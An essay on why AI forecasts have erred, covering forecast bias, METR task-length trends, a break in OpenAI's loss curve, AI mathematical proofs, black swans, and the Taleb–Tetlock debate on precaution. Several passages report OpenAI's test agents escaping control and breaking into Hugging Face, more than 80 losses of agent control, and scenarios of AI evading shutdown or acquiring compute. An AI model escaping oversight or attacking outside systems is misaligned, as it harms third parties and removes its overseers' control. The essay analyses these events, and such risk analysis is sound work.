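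Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. What they said would happen in six months generally took six to eighteen months.

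The forecasts Todd scored include two he made himself after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025. He was more optimistic than most of the panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
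| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

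*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in 2025, in which AI soon takes over its own development. Todd reports that events overall have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, so it overestimated the pace of AI progress, but it still underestimated revenue. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, by contrast, was $225 billion, which now looks high.

Company leaders do much worse on AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve it tracks, and only the Olympiad medal had come true on time. The failures included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, by Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site picks the most prominent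 predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that is six months too early is marked as a miss, just like one that is a century too early. Todd's estimate of how late things were is more useful for deciding how much to discount the next such claim.

### Bias and noise

Being wrong in one direction is a different problem from facing an unpredictable world. For a set of similar forecasts,

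average squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

Bias is the average error, and noise is the scatter around that average, measured by the variance. Suppose five events happen 6, 8, 5, 7 and 4 months earlier than forecast. The average squared error is 38, and 36 of that comes from the bias of six months. If the pattern continues, a forecaster who makes every date six months earlier will cut the average squared error to 2. Now suppose the events come 6 months early, 8 late, 5 early, 7 late and 4 early. The average squared error is still 38, but all of it is noise, so shifting every date by the same amount won't reduce it.

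All six forecasts in the table were too low, which looks like bias. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts were more accurate after that. An improvement is what we would expect if the problem was bias, although he was judging his own forecasts and had less than a year of them to judge.

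A wrong growth rate produces bias that gets worse with distance. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, compiles the measure of task length that Clark cites. It first estimated that the length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that newer models brought the estimate down to about three and a half. Over two years, the old rate multiplies task length by about 11 and the new one by about 116. Someone who relied on the old rate would be too low by a factor of nearly eleven, even if progress had been perfectly smooth. (METR's original report did mention that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for this.)

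The same kind of error can move a date by decades. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AGI would arrive by comparing the growth of computing power with several guesses about how much AGI would need, including one based on the human brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says her premises mostly held up, but argues that her date in the 2050s was about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived, so this is a judgement about what now seems plausible. Such an error is easy to make even with sound premises. If someone in 2020 expects the necessary growth to take 33 years and it happens twice as fast, the date moves from 2053 to about 2036.

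Some apparent forecasting errors are measurement errors. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to find its upper limit.

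The trend is more reliable than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move a model's score by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Measurement error of this kind could therefore explain why a forecast missed one model's score by a factor of two, but not why the doubling time halved.

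### Whether the errors are growing

Nobody appears to have measured whether forecasts of AI progress over a fixed period are becoming less accurate. Measuring this would take a long series of similar questions, but AI tests rarely last long enough, because people stop using them once models score near 100%.

It is hard to do without such a series, as a rough comparison shows. In August 2021, forecasters answering questions from Steinhardt expected the best AI score on a set of competition maths problems to reach about 13% by June 2022. It reached about 50%. Measured as odds (the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones), the result was seven times the forecast. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was 32%, and the score about a year later was 94%, which in odds is 33 times the forecast.

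The two errors are hard to compare, even though the second looks much larger, because the first forecast came from a group and the second from one person, and the tests were different. Small changes in a score near 100% also change the odds a lot. If the FrontierMath score had been 85%, Todd would have been off by a factor of 12. Faster progress also makes errors larger even when forecasters are just as skilled, as it does in forecasts of the costs of ordinary products.

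Other forecasts have overestimated AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data on how OpenAI's staff work with AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Naam says the gap is widening every month. But he is tracking the same forecasts over time, and errors normally grow as forecasts reach further ahead. To show that forecasting is getting worse, he would need to find that four-month forecasts made in October were less accurate than those made in June.

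### A break in the loss curve

The strongest candidate for a regime change in AI comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a sample that the company kept out of training. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%.

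*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Someone who extended the first line from February to mid-November would have expected loss to fall by less than 0.02. On the second line it fell by about 0.12, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

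This meets the definition of a regime change, because a model fitted to the earlier data clearly failed. The size of the change is less certain, because there are only 13 models and the date of the break comes from the same data. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and even four times would be a large change.

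gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a fairly ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. The figures mostly fit this. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but hardly at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The main exception in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. If the company was catching up, some of the fall in 2026 would have come earlier had it not been stuck, and the fall should slow once it has caught up. OpenAI similarly credits long-term investment in research and computing for most of the acceleration, and automation for only part of it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

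The flat years may also be partly an artefact of a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can hide real progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for it. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's overall shape is an artefact, but the philosopher Toby Ord worries that it is.

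Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of loss with an index that combines many test results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the three but scored 137, below o3.

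This may help explain why, as Techkoll reports, METR found no matching break in two such indexes when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

Anthropic's test scores, however, do show a break. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that its models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders can't check it.

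The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason step by step before answering. Anthropic's doubling may have come from the same technique a year later, in which case the frontier of AI has sped up only once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the earlier speed-up on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speed-up was not very mysterious, since people had already seen one elsewhere. METR replies, in effect, that a breakthrough could have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

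Either way, the finding surprised people who knew that earlier forecasts had been too slow. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's upper figure is METR's lower one, so he may not have been far wrong. But correcting for bias works only while the bias stays the same size, so a forecaster who has adjusted to one trend will be too slow again if it steepens.

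### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI admits that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so even a perfect forecast of loss would not have shown what the models could do. It had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before one with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results.

AI produced major mathematical results decades sooner than most AI researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. An OpenAI model seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, and in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and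 Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

A median of 2054 doesn't reveal what chance the researchers gave to 2026. But suppose one of them thought the chance was the same every year, with even odds of success within thirty years. The probability of success by September 2026, less than two years after the survey, would then be

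1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 4%

That is just below the 5% threshold for a surprise, and someone who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the early years an even lower probability. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt did predict it in July 2025, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The researchers expected AI to solve such problems eventually, but not so soon. Unlike Taleb's turkey, which does not foresee the butcher, they had considered the possibility. They underestimated the pace of AI progress, as forecasters usually have. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap turned out to be small.

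Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls answers to old questions appearing one after another in a single Slack thread after the upgrade. If one improvement in one model produced many of the hundreds of results, they count as something closer to one surprise than to several hundred.

### Where change came late

Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have often predicted change too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. They have not, and one projection is that the number of radiologists will grow by 26% in the coming decades. In an interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), Hinton gives two reasons why his prediction failed. Cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and he had based his view of the profession on a former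 student who only read scans and never talked to patients.

His forecast about computers reading scans was much better than his forecast about jobs. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction for AI in general. He argues that the people who said AI would improve very quickly were right, which makes the lack of economic growth and of job losses even more puzzling. But Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected this. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while".

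In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was "moderately bearish" about AI in the short term. AI companies were paying experts to help train models in one skill after another, which suggested to him that the models could not learn on the job as people do. In November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

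Later that month the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation requires more than matching experts, so the two men are less than a decade apart on any one question. But they still disagreed after both had seen the Riemann proof.

### How far surprises should move belief

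Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a technological transition is near, and that a run of surprises like the recent one would be 80% likely if the transition were near and 50% likely otherwise. Their starting odds are 20/80, or 0.25. The surprises multiply those odds by 80/50, or 1.6, which gives odds of 0.4, or a probability of about 29%.

How far belief should rise depends heavily on the 50%, the chance of such a run when no transition is near. Poor forecasting raises that chance. Superforecasters made their reputations on geopolitics and might have underestimated AI at any time in its recent history. So does the number of forecasts, since panels and websites now track many measures of AI that few people were forecasting ten years ago. Attention has also grown, as the count of papers in Pedersen's fit suggested, so people hear about the forecasts that failed badly and seldom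 about the ones that were nearly right. If all this makes a run of surprises 75% likely without a transition, belief should rise only from 20% to 21%, but if the chance is 20%, belief should rise to 50%.

It is easy to count one surprise several times. Someone who treats the Olympiad medal, the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof as independent evidence, and multiplies the odds by 1.6 for each, will raise a 20% probability to 51%. Most of that increase is a mistake, because all three depend on AI getting better at mathematics.

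The direction of a surprise also matters. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed because AI changed less than he expected, so it would be odd to treat the failure as a sign of a transition just because the forecast was wrong. The proofs are evidence for a transition because they show that AI is more capable than people thought. Someone who has already raised their estimate of the chance of a transition because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis should not raise it again because the proof was a surprise.

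## Whether advanced AI is a black swan, and whether to predict or to prepare

Surprising results are modest evidence about how close AGI is, but AGI itself could also be a surprise. In 2022 McAleese described four consequences that would follow if its creation were a black swan. He offered this as one way of looking at the future, which might not apply.

If AGI is a black swan, its date will be hard to predict. Breakthroughs are often one-off events, sometimes made by a single person, so forecasters have few past cases to average. Nobody is sure which trends matter. The first AGI may also have strengths and weaknesses so unlike a person's that people fail to recognise it. McAleese therefore advises readers who see a forecast such as "50% by 2040" to assume a very wide range of dates, and to remember that the real date could fall outside that range.

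When a forecast covers a wide range of years, it is hard to tell whether the arrival date is a surprise. Someone who spreads their forecast for AGI evenly over 25 years gives each year a 4% chance, so whichever year it arrives will be one they considered unlikely. A surprise about timing is informative only if the question was fixed beforehand, such as whether AGI will exist by 2030.

AGI's effects will also be hard to predict and could be extreme, up to human extinction. McAleese advises giving any particular story about the future a low probability, since every added detail makes it less likely, but also taking extreme outcomes more seriously than most people do. These are compatible because many unlikely routes can lead to the same outcome. A hundred routes to extinction, each with a 0.1% chance and no overlap, would add up to a 10% chance.

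The last consequence is that past experience will be of little use. McAleese says that the First World War and Chernobyl had no precedent either. His evidence for the war is good, because bond prices often move before wars but did not move before that one. Chernobyl is a weaker example, because a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down seven years earlier. Past experience may therefore be more useful than he allows.

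The main objection came from a commenter, who wrote that people have predicted AGI "for ages" and that only its exact shape and timing are unknown. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. McAleese partly concedes the point in the essay, calling AGI a known unknown and saying that black swans are usually unknown unknowns.

The objection is right about the general idea of AGI, but people can predict a technology in outline and still be astonished by what it does. Taleb counts the spread of the Internet as a black swan, although forecasters in 1964 expected a central data store with wide access. Whether an event is a black swan also depends on what the observer expected. A researcher who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 cannot call its arrival a black swan, but a school or a pension fund that has never considered it could.

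### A break-in of a kind people had imagined

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a useful test of the black swan label. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California sued in November, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment when it knew the models were dangerous. No court has ruled on this claim yet. Each side has an interest in its description, because a company is less to blame for an attack that nobody could have foreseen.

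Both descriptions could still be true, because they differ in how much detail they include. Suppose that in January 2026 someone gave a 50% chance that some AI company's models would break into an outside system during testing that year. They might have given OpenAI a one in four chance of being the company, July one in twelve of being the month and Hugging Face one in fifty of being the target. The chance of the event that actually happened was then about 1 in 4,800. (The numbers are invented.)

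Any event can be made to look improbable by describing it in enough detail, or expected by describing it vaguely enough ("something will go wrong with AI"), so anyone counting surprises has to choose the level of detail in advance. The most useful level is the one at which a prediction would have led somebody to act differently. For example, OpenAI could have isolated its tests better without knowing the month or the target.

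People had foreseen this class of event. Fortune (2026) reports that AI safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and that others often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. Reports of past warnings are easy to collect afterwards, so a dated record is better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes the institute's April and June 2025 exercises on a loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They showed that monitoring and emergency response lagged well behind what the models could do. Such exercises don't estimate probabilities, but these show that people had considered this kind of event more than a year before it happened.

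OpenAI also had more immediate warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hindsight is a valid excuse here, as it was for the American diplomats who could not tell which of their cables would prove historic. Judging how good the signals were would require knowing how many similar ones were not followed by an incident. According to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those cases came before July, one more signal may not have stood out, but a larger incident should not have been a shock.

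Even people who expected events of this kind seem to have learned something from this particular attack. Platformer reports that Ajeya Cotra, who had warned of such scenarios and helped METR investigate the attack, wrote afterwards about how the investigation had changed her understanding.

The attack was therefore not a black swan for the AI industry. It also lacked the extreme impact that Taleb's definition requires, since Hugging Face detected and contained it. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) suggests placing events on a scale from white through gray to black instead of sorting them into two groups. On that scale, the attack belongs close to Covid-19, which the paper puts nearer the white end because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years before.

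### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

Taleb advises putting less effort into predicting rare events and more into limiting the damage they can do. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, give the example of Dutch dykes, which engineers design for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record. To do this, the engineers need to know how high the water could rise, but not when it will.

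A forecast that gives only the probability of a disaster leaves out its size. For heights this hardly matters. The average height of men over two metres tall is about 2.02 metres, so anyone who knows that a man has passed the threshold knows his height quite well. Losses from wars or pandemics are different. If the chance of a loss above x falls in proportion to x^(−a), then among losses that exceed a threshold K, the average is

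K + K/(a − 1) = K × a/(a − 1)

The extra term is the sum, over every size above K, of the chance that a loss larger than K also exceeds that size. When a is 1.5, the average loss above any threshold is three times the threshold. Losses above $1 billion average $3 billion, and losses above $10 billion average $30 billion. This is why Taleb says in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) that there is no "typical" disaster under fat tails.

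The table shows the expected cost of losses above $1 billion when the chance of one is 2% a year.

| Exponent a | Average loss beyond the threshold | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times the threshold | $30 million |
| 2 | 2 times | $40 million |
| 1.5 | 3 times | $60 million |
| 1.1 | 11 times | $220 million |
| 1 or less | No finite average | No finite figure |

A forecaster who says 2% will earn the same Brier score in every row, but an insurer who charged the premium from the top row would go bankrupt in the lower ones. The expected loss can grow even when the probability falls. If the chance of a loss above $1 billion drops from 2% to 1% while the exponent drops from 3 to 1.1, the expected loss rises from $30 million to $110 million.

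Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, add that small errors in a probability can produce very large errors in the estimated size of a loss. Suppose planners want to withstand all but the worst 1% of losses, but their method leaves out only the worst 0.5%. With an exponent of 1.5, they prepare for a loss 1.6 times as large as they intended. With an exponent of 0.5, it is four times as large. Taleb and colleagues put the exponent for pandemics well below 1. A pandemic can't kill more people than exist, so the true average death toll must be finite, but it could still be far larger than the average of past pandemics.

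Forecasts that give a single number have a related problem. In one example from the 2020 paper, 85% of outcomes fall below the average and half fall below 13% of it. A forecaster who always predicts the average will usually be too high, often by a lot. One who predicts the typical outcome will look accurate until a disaster happens. As a rule of thumb, the paper treats any variable with a tail exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. With an exponent of about 1.13, it would take a hundred trillion observations to estimate the average as precisely as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

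Uncertain growth can produce such tails by itself. Suppose a quantity multiplies by e^r in a year, and the growth rate r follows an exponential distribution, which has thin tails and an average of 1/λ. Then

P(e^r > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ)

This is a power law with exponent λ. If the same growth rate lasts for t years, the exponent is λ/t, so the tail gets fatter the further ahead one looks. With an average growth rate of 0.25 a year, the exponent is 4 after one year and 1 after four years, when the average outcome is no longer finite. This is relevant to AI because forecasters disagree about growth rates and the quantities that matter compound.

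The argument doesn't apply to every technology. Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts also involve compounding, but with much less uncertainty. In their solar example, about 58% of outcomes fall below the average and the median is 92% of the average, so a single number is a reasonable summary. The argument also doesn't apply to questions with only two possible answers. Taleb accepts yes-or-no forecasts for elections and for whether a patient survives. Whether AI can win a gold medal at a mathematics competition is also a yes-or-no question, but how much harm a more capable AI would do is a matter of degree.

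### Precaution against ruin

For the worst outcomes, Taleb goes further and argues that people should not take the risk at all. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that when an action might cause severe harm to everyone, its supporters must show that it is safe. They restrict this rule to irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction, and accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else.

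Their main reason is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure has a probability p of ending everything, the chance of ruin after n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the total chance of ruin is about 10% after a thousand exposures and 63% after ten thousand, even though each one might have looked reasonable. Proponents of this argument conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

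The formula doesn't quite support that conclusion, because it assumes that people repeat the gamble indefinitely and never get better at it. If each exposure were half as dangerous as the last, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000. For AI, the total risk depends on whether safety improves faster than the models become more dangerous, which the formula cannot show.

Their other reason is that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But the same argument can count against refusing a technology, because refusal can also carry a risk of ruin. For example, a society that never developed rockets could not deflect an asteroid. Once both choices carry some chance of infinite loss, we cannot choose between them without comparing the probabilities.

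Taleb and colleagues answer the objection that nothing is totally safe, not even crossing the road, by pointing out that one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. They also say that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. The distinction between local and spreading harm is the strongest part of the paper. It explains why they accept small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents stay fairly local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed.

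The crops also show how hard the rule is to apply. Most biologists see no plausible way for them to destroy humanity. Taleb and colleagues answer that a record without disasters proves little, just as surviving Russian roulette does not make the game safe. But everybody knows Russian roulette can kill, while the dispute over the crops is about whether they could cause such a disaster at all. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the critics they answer, has long argued that precaution against one risk often creates another. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a source of danger to adding a remedy, because remedies have unforeseen effects too. But Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect OpenAI's agents, so adding technology sometimes works, at least against a local harm.

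Some AI risks plausibly meet the paper's tests for precaution, but most do not. A superintelligence that escaped human control could do irreversible harm everywhere, while a chatbot that gives one person bad advice could not. The boundary is less clear when software is copied, because a flaw in one copy is in all of them.

### Whether preparation needs probabilities

The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research programme that identified superforecasters and won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Taleb and colleagues call the use of such tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues answer that the tournaments were never meant for that. The agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Over four years and more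 than 400 questions, the programme's average Brier scores (lower is more accurate) were 25% to 70% lower than those of the other groups, including a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information.

Tetlock and colleagues see forecasting and preparing as separate jobs. Forecasters try to tell real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The figures below, which they call rough approximations, illustrate the trade-off.

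| Real threats caught | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Forecasting skill can matter even in the bottom row, which is closest to what Taleb wants. Of every hundred harmless technologies, the better forecasters would let ten go ahead and the others only four, which is a large difference if those technologies are valuable.

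Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution depends on unstated probability estimates. Nobody can prepare for every threat, and without some way to dismiss implausible ones, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. Taleb admits that there are "frivolous risk claims" and limits his rule to multiplicative processes with fat tails. This limit excludes some claims, but it doesn't determine how improbable a threat must be before people may ignore it.

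*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) puts the hidden number into a formula. It deals with events that nobody has listed, which are the ones that trouble Taleb most. The decision-maker gives all of them together a weight and assumes some minimum advantage for the safe option if one of them occurs. Under one of the paper's decision rules, the safe option wins if

weight × minimum advantage > advantage of the risky option in the listed cases

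If the unlisted events have a weight of 5% and the minimum advantage is 100 units, the risky option has to be better by at least 5 units in the listed cases to win. Someone who gives the unlisted events a weight of 1% would require only 1 unit. People who disagree about precaution will often be disagreeing about something like this weight, though it is not exactly a probability.

Better probability estimates are useful only when they change a decision, and each side picks an example that suits it. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president would have done in late 2019 if warnings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it makes if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea goes from 15% to 17%. If preparing costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 5%, so only the pandemic forecast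 changes the decision. If preparing costs 16%, only the South China Sea forecast does.

For a given exponent above 1, doubling the probability doubles the expected loss, so Taleb and colleagues go too far when they write that skill at predicting the probability gives no information about expected loss. They are right that the exponent can matter more. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 multiplies the expected loss by 3.7, a bigger change than most improvements to the probability estimate would make. They propose estimating the exponent from the largest past events, and have done so for wars and pandemics. That isn't possible for AGI, which has caused no losses to measure.

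Tetlock and colleagues concede that forecasting skill probably disappears as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point. It may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about catastrophes. A later result is discouraging even for a simple yes-or-no question without a fat tail, since superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI success that came three years later.

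The quarrel is also personal. Taleb and Tetlock wrote a paper together in 2013. Tetlock recalls that they recognised the two approaches as complementary in it, while Taleb says it showed "the exact opposite". Tetlock challenged Taleb to be open about how his investment strategy had performed. Taleb refused, saying that a single track record proves nothing. He then asked why superforecasters were not rich, although that question also treats track records as evidence.

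### Choosing what to prepare for

In a reply to a comment on his essay, McAleese says that resilience, which he takes to be Taleb's general advice, would not be effective for AGI. He wants people to imagine a wide range of scenarios instead, so that unknown unknowns become known ones. He doesn't explain why resilience would fail, but one reason is that it assumes somebody will be left to recover. Taleb would agree about outcomes like that, since his rule is to avoid ruin rather than withstand it, so the two men disagree less than McAleese suggests.

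OpenAI's leaders have argued for "AI resilience", meaning the ability of organisations and people to withstand AI-driven disruption and recover quickly. They compare it to seat belts and better roads. Car crashes are local, independent accidents, which Taleb contrasts with contagion, so the comparison works for many harms from AI but not for those that spread.

Nobody can be robust against everything. A company that keeps offline copies of its data can recover from a break-in, but the copies don't help if an AI system persuades employees to hand over money. Deciding which harms to guard against requires a list of scenarios and at least a rough idea of which ones matter most. Another commenter on McAleese's essay proposed listing dangerous ingredients instead of whole scenarios. The examples were software whose goals nobody understands, copies spread so widely that nobody can switch them all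 off, and the ability to obtain more computing power. People can watch for an ingredient without guessing how a scenario would unfold, which avoids the problem of improbable details.

Imagining scenarios isn't enough either. More than a year before OpenAI's agents escaped, the Institute for Security and Technology had imagined a loss of control at an AI laboratory and found through exercises that monitoring was inadequate, but too few people acted on the scenario.

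When Taleb discussed AI in interviews in 2025 and 2026, he mostly talked about markets. He warned that AI's pioneers may lose their place to later companies, as early search engines did to Google, and he recommended hedging. In making these points, he didn't treat surprises as a sign of an approaching transition.

They do fit his view of forecasting. His 2019 paper describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent. If shares have a 90% chance of rising 2% and a 10% chance of falling 30%, the average result is a loss of 1.2%. An investor can likewise expect AI companies to do well and still pay for protection against a crash.

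That protection covers only one kind of harm. An option that pays out when AI shares collapse will help its owner if the technology disappoints investors. But if AI works so well that the owner loses their job to it, the shares may rise, and the option would then expire worthless.
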